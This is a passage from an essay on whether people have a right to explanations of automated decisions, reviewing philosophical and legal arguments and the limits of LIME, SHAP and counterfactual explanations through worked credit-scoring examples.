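Most of this debate is about what to tell the affected person or the public, but Strandburg (2019) argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that institutions also need explanations internally. In a large system, some people set goals, others turn them into criteria, and others apply the criteria to cases. For example, a legislature might decide that disabled people should get enough help to live at home, an agency might write the formula for their budgets, and a caseworker might apply it. Each has to know what the others meant and did, and an inscrutable model can make that harder at every step.

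Strandburg focuses on the people who write the criteria, and compares their work with how agencies make regulations. Agencies must give reasons for a new regulation, partly so others can check whether it serves its purpose. She thinks developers of an inscrutable model can still do much of this by explaining its purpose, design and use. To that extent, she supports Selbst and Barocas's remedy.

But she also identifies benefits of understanding a model's rules that such explanations can't replace. Without that understanding, it is harder to tell how the model will treat an unusual person or a situation that wasn't in its data. Data scientists and subject experts also find it harder to work together, because the experts have no rule to comment on. For example, a record of how developers built the pneumonia model might have shown only genuine hospital data and good test results. The doctors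 recognised the mistake because they could read what the model had learned about asthma.

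## Do people have a moral claim to an explanation?

Lawmakers can create a right to an explanation without deciding whether people deserve one. Philosophers have asked whether an institution wrongs someone by refusing to explain a decision, even if no statute requires an explanation. Their answers also affect what an explanation should contain, which depends on the interest it is meant to protect.

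### Knowing the rules you live under

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a statistical model to identify poorly performing teachers and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the firings to them. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation.

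She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that rights limit what decision-makers may do. On this view, a proposed limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and must do so better than the alternatives would. The burdens it imposes must also be light enough that nobody could reasonably reject it.

The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having some say in an institution's rules, planning under those rules (for example, by getting the qualifications for a job), and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends on accountability, since it makes little sense to spend three years on a qualification if an employer can overlook it and nobody will correct the error.

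Vredenburgh limits the claim to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control important goods such as credit. Her argument doesn't depend on computers, and would apply equally to a welfare office that kept its rules secret.

Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm to show that explanations are necessary. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint using only the friend's information, without an explanation from the employers. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score needs the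 employer's reasons, because they may not realise that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

Behm's father was a lawyer and knew enough to act without an explanation, so the example could also support giving everyone a free lawyer, which might do as much good as giving everyone an explanation. Vredenburgh wants people to have both, but her argument works only if lawyers would often fail without explanations, and Behm's father at least managed to file a complaint without one.

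### Rules, reasons and free experts

Vredenburgh asks for something different from what CK won at the Court of Justice. She thinks people who want to influence or contest a rule need to know what it is and the main reasons for it, much like the information in the notice that American agencies publish with a proposed regulation. People who want to plan need to know the rule and something about cause and effect, such as what generally makes borrowers more likely to repay. Following a counterfactual explanation may only improve an applicant's score, whereas acting on this knowledge should make them a safer borrower.

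Such explanations have to be affordable as well as useful. A simple explanation may leave out what a particular applicant needs, but giving everybody a personal one would cost a lot. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules in broad terms and providing free experts and advocates to help people use them. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. Previously, a caseworker could have told them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant could.

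She gives an Australian example to show that people can often correct mistakes without an individual explanation. The government assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year and sent welfare debt notices on that basis, an error similar to Michigan's. Many recipients had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could work out what was wrong with their own notices.

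To describe a complex model in broad terms, developers may have to build a simpler one that imitates it, and Vredenburgh accepts that the imitation will sometimes be inaccurate. If the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to comply. She is more willing to accept rough explanations for benefits, provided that applicants are equally well placed to use them. How strict she is therefore depends largely on whether a decision is classified as distributing a benefit or an entitlement. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law, but Citron and Pasquale pointed out that hardly anyone is legally entitled to a loan.

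Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from informed consent. They argue that consent is not a single, complete transaction, because companies later use data in ways that nobody could have described at the start. If people agreed to such uses on trust, a later explanation is part of what the company owes them. This argument works best for a customer who agreed to something, and is harder to apply to a tenant whose landlord bought a score from a company the tenant had never heard of.

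### Are there better ways to protect people?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that a state must justify its power on grounds its citizens can accept. In each case, they argue that the right would be unnecessary, that nobody could fulfil it, or that something else would better secure what people care about.

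Critics also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. By the same reasoning, a lender could test a model on thousands of past cases and not worry about how it reached each result. But a patient can usually refuse a drug, whereas a borrower can't opt out of a score that every bank uses. Good average results also don't help someone whose credit file contains another person's debts.

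Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to discover that an individual decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. This is the most doubtful step in their argument, because it depends on how often errors occur and how else people could find them.

Errors were common in some of the American benefits cases, especially among Michigan's fraud findings. That doesn't refute Karlan and Kugelberg, because official reviews, not explanations to claimants, uncovered those errors. But the reviews came after the state had taken people's money, and earlier explanations might often have prevented that.

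Rarity may also matter less than they suggest. Most defendants might be convicted correctly without a lawyer, but nobody knows in advance which ones need one, so it makes sense to give them all the right to one. The same could be true of explanations if they are cheap enough to provide. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that counterfactual explanations take little computation and don't require anyone to examine the model's inner workings, which answers part of the objection about cost.

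Huang and Grote are less optimistic that counterfactuals help people contest a decision. They distinguish this from recourse, which means getting a better result next time, and from justifying the model as a whole. Experts can establish that a model is reliable from its overall record, and the public can rely on their work. But the person contesting a decision has to find the error, and Huang and Grote conclude that a counterfactual is an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation.

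The applicant in the earlier example had lived at the same address for twelve years, but the file recorded only three. The invented lender could truthfully say that an income of 62,500 euros would have been enough, and the applicant would still not know about the mistake. Huang and Grote propose letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. If the applicant entered twelve years at the address, the model would predict approval. Since the applicant has already lived there that long, the file must be wrong. Showing the applicant the file would reveal this more directly, but the queries would also help people check how the model treats correctly recorded information.

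### Which decisions need reasons?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that some decisions, such as refusing a loan, need explaining, but he objects to requiring AI systems in general to be explainable. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she has no idea why she suddenly started dancing. He thinks whether an action needs explaining depends on what it is and whom it might harm, and that we should apply the same standard to machines.

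Many uses of machine learning would then need no explanation. Robbins mentions a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. He says it can't cause harm, because a patient whose case it misses is no worse off than without it. His argument leaves out automation bias, as he partly admits in a footnote. An operator who would have recognised the cardiac arrest alone might wait for the computer to confirm it. The example still supports his view that accuracy can matter more than reasons, but people would have to measure how accurate the operator and the system are together.

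Robbins argues that opaque models should not make decisions that do need reasons. Suppose a lender's model explains each refusal and an employee checks whether the explanation is acceptable. To do this, the employee must already know which considerations are acceptable. But if the lender knows that, Robbins argues, it could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

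The dilemma holds only if knowing which considerations are acceptable is enough to write the program. A lender may be sure that income, debts and missed payments are all legitimate considerations but not know how to weigh them, which it can learn from data. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. The doctors who examined the pneumonia model saw that its rule about asthma was wrong, but they could hardly have listed every correct rule in advance. Robbins accepts that a model may reveal a useful consideration nobody had thought of, but says that people could then program it by hand. That may be feasible for one new consideration, but much less so if the model's advantage comes from combining hundreds of them.

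*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) agrees with Robbins that the decision is what people must be able to explain, but leaves more room for opaque systems. It advises against uses in which AI largely replaces human decision-making and people only check the output, but allows opaque systems in other roles, even in high-risk decisions. For example, a benefits office might use one to find relevant documents in a long file, which a caseworker then reads before deciding for reasons she can state. This division of work is sensible if she really decides for those reasons. But if the system regularly leaves out documents that would help the claimant, her explanation may be sincere and complete as far as she knows, and still miss the main cause of the refusal.

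Robbins also differs from Vredenburgh about who should receive an explanation. He thinks its main purpose is to keep a human in control, so it should go to the person using the system, such as a doctor who can judge whether a scan supports a diagnosis. Vredenburgh focuses on the people subject to the decision, and a doctor's understanding does not by itself help a patient who wants to challenge the doctor.

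### Can people explain their own decisions?

A bank that replaces loan officers with a model may ask why the model has to meet a standard the officers never met. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues raise this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They support some kind of right to an explanation, but think that many proposals demand more of machines than anyone can get from people. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee said that AI that substantially affects someone's life was unacceptable unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such a rule would keep accurate systems out of the fields that most need them.

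Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can explain behaviour by describing physical matter, by describing how a mechanism works, or by treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her evening better than describing her neurons would. Judges and officials explain themselves in the same way. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should also be of this kind, instead of describing the insides of the model.

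Their argument depends partly on evidence that people are poor at identifying the causes of their own choices. The best-known source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

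Nisbett ran another experiment, with Nancy Bellows, that is closer to hiring. Students read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre and then judged her. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. For most judgements, the students were wrong about which details had influenced them. Their answers resembled the guesses of people who had not read the file, which suggests the students relied on common ideas about what influences people. The students were much more accurate about what had affected their view of her intelligence.

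Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

These experiments are good evidence that a sincere explanation can be unfaithful, but not that people's reasons are usually false. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no real difference to report, and the students had no rules to apply or record to keep. By contrast, when a caseworker refuses a benefit on the ground that the claimant earns more than the legal limit, others can check the income and the limit. She may be biased, and her written reason may not have caused the decision, but an appeal body can still ask whether that reason justifies the decision.

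The evidence also doesn't settle whether we should expect less of machines or more of people. An employer who learns that interviewers misjudge their own motives might hide applicants' photographs and make interviewers score each answer separately. The experiments support such extra demands on people at least as well as they support leniency towards software.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the double standard argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and that, if so, wanting it to be more transparent is a mistake. Hill rejects the second premise, and there are several good reasons to doubt it.

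Some faults can be found only if someone explains how the system works. Michigan's system could have told a claimant that it suspected fraud because she had reported no earnings in a week when she earned $600. She would have needed to know that the system had divided her earnings for the quarter evenly across its thirteen weeks to discover that this plausible reason was false. Finding a fault in a shared model is also worth more effort than finding the same fault in one loan officer's habits, because the model's fault affects everyone it scores rather than one officer's customers.

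Machines are also easier to examine without wronging anyone. Searching a loan officer's mind, even if we could do it, would violate the officer's right to privacy. A bank can run its model a thousand times with one fact changed without raising that problem. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for humans, and perhaps stricter, because explaining an algorithm can be cheaper. These arguments support a higher standard for algorithms only where the methods for examining and explaining them work.

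In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli puts humans in the same class as the most complex machine-learned models, whose workings even experts can't follow. He argues that an explanation in terms of reasons is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided it also tracks how the system behaves. He accepts that some situations call for a deeper explanation, so the two sides are closer than the phrase "double standard" suggests. For example, a refused applicant may need only reasons, while an engineer looking for a fault needs to know how the system works.

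The reasons given must match how the decision-maker behaves. If a lender says it refused someone because of high debts, it should tend to approve similar people whose debts are low. Otherwise the stated reason doesn't help the applicant plan ahead or contest the refusal, however natural it sounds.

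## Do the standard explanation methods give true and useful reasons?

A lender that uses a short formula can read its reasons for a refusal from the calculation, but one that uses a model people can't interpret needs a post-hoc method to produce them. It can use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output, or counterfactual explanations like those the Court of Justice suggested. Lenders would mostly use these methods on models too complicated to check by hand, but the invented lender's formula is a good test because anyone can see whether the explanation is right.

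### Dividing a score among its inputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. An analyst takes one applicant, makes up a large number of altered versions of that person and runs the model on each. Versions that resemble the applicant get a high weight and distant ones a low weight. The analyst then fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

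L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π measures how close each version is to the applicant, L is the weighted squared difference between the two models' outputs, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of inputs.

If the analyst used the invented lender's three inputs unchanged and set no such limit, LIME would return the lender's own weights of 2, 5 and −40. These are correct but easy to misread. The −40 looks most important, partly because it is the effect of a whole missed payment, while the 2 is the effect of only a thousand euros. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands, its weight would be 20 instead of 2. The weights would also be the same for every applicant, so they wouldn't show what was unusual about this one.

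LIME succeeds here because each extra year at an address always adds five points. In the 1980 scorecard that Selbst and Barocas cite, the points fell at first as time at an address increased, and recovered only years later. For someone who moved in a year ago, LIME with a narrow definition of closeness would report that staying longer lowers the score. With a wide definition, it might report that time at the address hardly matters. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) showed that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of importance even when there is only one variable.

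LIME also generates its altered applicants at random, so two runs can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned against overlooking the sources of uncertainty in LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues had themselves pointed out that if a model's behaviour changes sharply even among very similar people, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result. It seems that a refused applicant should at least be shown this measurement.

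Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players has earned together. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players. It starts from the average prediction for some group of people, adds the facts about the applicant one by one, and records how much the prediction changes each time. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The result for input i is its Shapley value:

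φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the analyst knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set with one input, and 1/3 when S contains both other inputs.

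For a plain weighted sum, most of this work is unnecessary. If the inputs are independent of one another, each input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The lender still has to choose the group, which could be people who only just pass or everyone who applies. The averages in the table below are invented.

| | Applicants at the pass mark | All applicants |
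|---|---|---|
| Average income, years at address, missed payments | 45, 6, 0.5 | 55, 5, 0.5 |
| Average score | 600 | 615 |
| Income | 2 × (40 − 45) = −10 | 2 × (40 − 55) = −30 |
| Years at address | 5 × (3 − 6) = −15 | 5 × (3 − 5) = −10 |
| Missed payments | −40 × (1 − 0.5) = −20 | −40 × (1 − 0.5) = −20 |
| Applicant's score | 600 − 45 = 555 | 615 − 60 = 555 |

The missed payment is the main reason when the applicant is compared with people who barely pass, because their incomes are only slightly higher. Income is the main reason when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, who earns much more. Neither answer is wrong. US credit rules accept either comparison group, so two honest lenders with identical formulas could give the same person different main reasons.

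Lundberg and Lee proved that theirs is the only way of dividing a prediction among its inputs that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is an advantage over LIME, whose usual settings can violate the first or third condition. But the proof does not establish which comparison group to use, and in the example that choice alone changes the order of the reasons.

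Shapley values are harder to interpret when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose another lender takes off 10 points for a recent move, 10 for a missed payment, but 60 for both together. The lender compares an applicant who has both with someone who has neither. If it adds the move first, the move accounts for 10 points and the missed payment for 50. In the other order, the numbers swap. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each input 30. But a clean payment record would have gained the applicant 50 points, because only the 10-point deduction for the move would remain. The applicant might wrongly conclude from the SHAP value that the gain would have been 30.

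Analysts also need the model's average prediction when some facts are unknown, and they commonly fill these in from other people's records as if the facts were unrelated. This can produce a record of a 20-year-old who has had a credit card for fifteen years. The explanation then depends partly on the model's predictions for people who can't exist, which the developers had no reason to make sensible.

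### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people act on a decision without teaching them how the model works. Their method searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces the desired result. Training a model usually means keeping the data fixed and adjusting the weights. Here the computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data. It looks for altered data x′ that solve

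min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the score for the altered data, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures the distance between the real and altered data. In practice, the computer increases λ until the altered score is close enough to the target.

The explanation then depends on how we measure distance, since a thousand euros and a year at an address have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical person is from the middle of the population, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which people find easier to follow.

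Suppose these typical deviations are 10,000 euros of income, five years at an address and one missed payment. The invented lender's applicant could have reached 600 points in several ways:

- an income of 62,500 euros, at a distance of 22.5 / 10 = 2.25
- twelve years at the address, at a distance of 9 / 5 = 1.8
- no missed payment and one more year at the address, at a distance of 1 / 1 + 1 / 5 = 1.2

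The last of these is the nearest. But if the typical deviation in income were 25,000 euros, the distance for the income change would be only 0.9, and the lender would tell the applicant to earn more. And if more than half of the applicants had never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation for missed payments would be zero, so someone would have to choose another number to divide by.

The nearest change may also be useless. The applicant can't go back and make the missed payment, though they can wait another year. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals and taking into account what a person can change.

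Their own experiments show that a poor choice of distance can produce impossible values. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam results and their race, which the dataset records only as black or white. They then had a computer look for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. With a simple distance measure, it proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, and gave race fractional and negative values. With the better measure and race restricted to its two recorded values, it did not change the earlier grades. One student would have received an average prediction if their exam result had been 33.5 instead of 28 and they had been white.

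The explanation showed that the network treated black students worse, but the same network's explanations for white students did not include race. Wachter and colleagues point out that the absence of a protected characteristic from a counterfactual is not evidence that the characteristic made no difference. They think large-scale statistical analysis finds systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

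Counterfactuals have one clear advantage over LIME. Once the lender has run its real model on the altered data, the statement is true of that model, with no approximation involved. It can still be bad advice. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 62,500 euros, but has to move to another city for it. The score is now

500 + 125 + 0 − 40 = 585

and the lender refuses again. The original explanation was correct if everything else stayed the same, but the applicant couldn't get the higher income without changing something else. Wachter and colleagues chose not to model such connections, partly because it is difficult to do accurately and partly because errors in a file often are independent of one another. That makes sense for someone checking their data, and much less for someone planning their next two years.

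### Who picks the explanation?

A lender could truthfully tell the same applicant that a missed payment has the largest weight, that income explains half of the gap to the average applicant, or that one more year and a clean record would have been enough for approval. *The disagreement problem in explainable machine learning* (Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, 2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about real models too, and that practitioners often used ad hoc rules to decide which one to believe.

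Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods make different comparisons. Comparing an applicant with all applicants can reasonably give a different result from comparing them with those who barely passed. But a refused applicant usually receives only one explanation and isn't told which comparison it uses. If the model is complicated, the applicant also can't tell whether two explanations differ because they use different comparisons or because one is a bad approximation.

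An honest analyst might report several answers, but a lender in a dispute has other interests. In *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that the party providing the explanation can exploit this freedom to choose when its interests conflict with the recipient's. The invented lender, for example, might expect complaints about the points it gives for years at an address. If it reports the two largest reasons and compares the applicant with people at the pass mark, it has to mention the address. If it compares the applicant with everyone, it can report income and the missed payment instead.

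The lender could also change the order of the reasons by regrouping the inputs. In the comparison with all applicants, income accounts for −30 points. If the lender splits this into salary at −18 and other income at −12, the missed payment moves into first place at −20, even though the score and the facts about the applicant are the same.

A company could also deliberately design a model to mislead these methods. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP use for their calculations. The resulting explanations could hide the discrimination. A SHAP report from a company that shows no discrimination is therefore weak evidence that its model doesn't discriminate. The study doesn't show that lenders build such models. An outsider who can run the model on real applicants' records is much harder to fool.

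These findings are all several years old, but they still matter because the methods are still in use. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe SHAP as one of the most popular explanation algorithms. They also cite recent mathematical work showing that neither SHAP values nor counterfactuals are informative about a model that may be arbitrarily complex. Without further information, such an explanation may reveal nothing reliable about how the model treats other people, or how it would treat the same applicant a year later.

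### Should lenders use simpler models?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin said developers should use understandable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If a simple model used as an explanation imitated the complex model perfectly, she argued, nobody would need the complex one. So some explanations must be wrong, and the person who receives one can't tell whether theirs is.

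Rudin also rejects the common belief that an understandable model must be less accurate. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret score in the Loomis case. The rules flag men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. A young man could see that the first rule counts his sex against him, which Loomis could never establish about COMPAS.

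Her claim about accuracy is most plausible for tables of meaningful facts, such as income and payment history, which most credit decisions use. SCHUFA's move to twelve criteria fits her argument, although the evidence that the new score predicts well comes from the company. A short list of rules that works is much harder to write for photographs or free text. A lender that wants to use an opaque model on ordinary financial records should at least have to show how much worse a simple one would be.

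Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree with Rudin about explanations but are less optimistic about accuracy. They imagine a law school that selects students by their entrance test and college grades. On data they invented for 150 applicants, a straight-line rule makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The network's boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, so the school explains it with a straight line that is close to the curve for typical applicants, who score around 165 on the test. According to the line, an applicant who scores 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. A student who relies on the explanation may spend a year planning around it and be rejected again.

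Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They compare them to a court clerk explaining why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and gives the missing diploma as the reason. That reason fits the morning's cases, but a missing blue T-shirt would have fitted just as well if everyone who got parole had worn one. The clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas at all.

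The charge of insincerity is fair when a simple model is used to explain a complex one, as in the law school example. It is less fair to Shapley values, which add up to the model's actual output, and it doesn't apply to a counterfactual that someone has checked on the real model. Babic and Cohen also find it suspicious that two applicants can get different explanations from the same system. That difference alone is weak evidence of insincerity, because a missed payment can matter more for one person than for another.

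In Babic and Cohen's example, the simple rule also seems to perform nearly as well as the network. It makes three more mistakes, but it wrongly rejects only one good applicant, while the network rejects two. The data are invented, so this is weak evidence about real admissions. Babic and Cohen expect a larger loss of accuracy in some fields, including parts of medicine, and oppose a general ban on opaque models, but they tentatively support a ban where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

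The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield disputes that people need the actual reason for a decision. She thinks a bank that refuses someone can give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if it doesn't know what led the model to refuse, as long as the decision follows the community's rules. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of clouds but says it was because of the distance between the planes, the follower will be unprepared the next time there are clouds. They also imagine a judge who cites a lack of remorse whenever he sentences a black defendant harshly, but never in cases with white defendants. The judge is discriminating even though he gives an acceptable reason for each sentence.

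The second example is more convincing for automated decisions. If a lender may give any acceptable reason, it can always avoid mentioning the unacceptable ones. Babic and Cohen admit that people often don't know their own motives, so the law can't demand a true account from every judge. But they argue that it can demand one from a lender, because the lender can choose a model whose reasons are available. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, Nicholson Price added that the problem persists with chatbots, which readily give users reasons for their answers.

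Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that even a true explanation is not enough. An applicant might learn that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, or that the bank would have approved a 50-year-old, but can't act on either fact except perhaps by complaining of age discrimination. Górski therefore reads the European right to an explanation broadly, as also requiring the lender to justify the decision legally. Combined with Babic and Cohen's argument, this means that the lender should say what led to the refusal and then defend that reason rather than a more respectable one.

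### Ratings and explanation cards

Companies that keep their complex models must still choose an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They weighted these properties by what they think each part of the AI Act requires. For explanations to affected people, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, ahead of Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, with 0.68. LIME got the lowest possible mark for both stability and resistance to manipulation. DiCE, a counterfactual method, got the top mark for naming only inputs that matter, but the lowest for stability, because repeated runs can suggest different changes.

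The decimals make these ratings look more exact than they are. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the marks, then revised all of them after reading the literature. They found that small changes to the legal weights didn't change the ranking, but they didn't check whether different marks would. They define stability as giving similar people similar explanations, yet they justify SHAP's 4 by saying that its results are usually stable for the same model and input. A lender could reasonably use the table to rule out LIME, but SHAP's first place doesn't show that the lender's own SHAP reports are accurate. Sovrano and colleagues also say that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

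Günther and colleagues make the more practical proposal that every explanation come with a card stating which conclusions the recipient may draw from it. They imagine a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars and has 4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise her balance to 14,000. She plans to earn more and save 5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that having more than 14,000 won't hurt, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has a higher income. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people similar advice. With a complicated model, any of these assumptions can be false.

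To write the card, the bank has to search around the suggested change to find out how far the approval extends. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it holds throughout some region around that change or if the same change works for similar applicants, and uninformative otherwise. The region could still be tiny, so the card has to state its size.

Their example uses a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, trained on old German credit data. The card's advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. According to the card, this works only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The warning about the checking account is valuable because few people would have guessed it. The card doesn't explain why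 such an account should count against the applicant, so they have good reason to ask the bank.

The cards for SHAP are more technical, and Günther and colleagues designed theirs for doctors. In one example, a model predicts heart disease, and SHAP gives a 43-year-old patient's age a value of −0.22, meaning it lowers the predicted risk. The values are higher for older patients, but this doesn't establish that the predicted risk rises with age, as a doctor might conclude. In another of their examples, the values rose in the same way, but the predicted risk fell when they changed only the patient's age. Age had also altered the contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The card shows the doctor how far the prediction moves when age changes, for the patient and the 50 most similar people. If the range is too wide, the doctor should not draw conclusions from the SHAP values.

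These cards would prevent some of the mistakes in the invented lender's case. A card could have warned the applicant that 62,500 euros is enough only if they stay at their address. But the lender would still choose the comparison group and the suggested change, and would write the card, so an auditor would have to check the claims by running the model. Günther and colleagues also leave future studies to test whether people understand the cards and misread fewer explanations with them.

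### What people do with explanations

Explanations have most clearly helped people find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them atheist. Anyone who saw the highlighted words could tell that the program would fail elsewhere. They also found that people without expertise could use LIME to pick the better of two models and to improve a bad one.

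The model that recognised wolves by the snow behind them comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately made it bad, and they showed its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Ten of them trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the pictures had mattered. The effect was large, but the group was small and anybody could recognise the fault. A refused borrower has to judge a single result, usually without training, and the fault may be a wrong number in a file that looks plausible.

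*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from a much larger set of experiments, in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its price, and others saw only its inputs and its answer. Those who saw a simple calculation with few inputs were better at predicting the model's estimates. But they didn't follow those estimates more closely, and seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

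Loan officers and caseworkers are supposed to correct the computer's mistakes, but even a perfectly faithful explanation may distract them from the odd fact that should have made them suspicious. Hiding the calculation would keep them from correcting a wrong weight. Employers could have them judge each case before they see the calculation, though the apartment experiments are not direct evidence that this would work for benefits or loans.

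In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, from 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues showed participants automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, with different kinds of explanation, and asked how just each decision was. One kind listed how much each input had counted, another described what change would have altered the result, and others compared the person with a similar case or with statistics about groups. The kind of explanation affected participants' judgments mainly when they saw several kinds. When they saw only one, as a refused borrower normally would, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation.

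## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search suit a model that takes a fixed list of facts and always returns the same number for them. A language model that screens job applicants takes a CV and a covering letter and returns a recommendation in prose, with reasons if someone asks for them. An employer with a legal duty to give reasons may be tempted to pass the model's reasons on to the applicant.

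### Why the older methods transfer badly

SHAP compares a model's output with and without each input. In a loan file the inputs are facts such as income, but in a covering letter they could be words, sentences or topics. Deleting the word "never" from "I have never missed a deadline" reverses the meaning, so the result depends on the new sentence as much as on the missing word. SHAP also needs an average applicant for comparison, and letters cannot be averaged.

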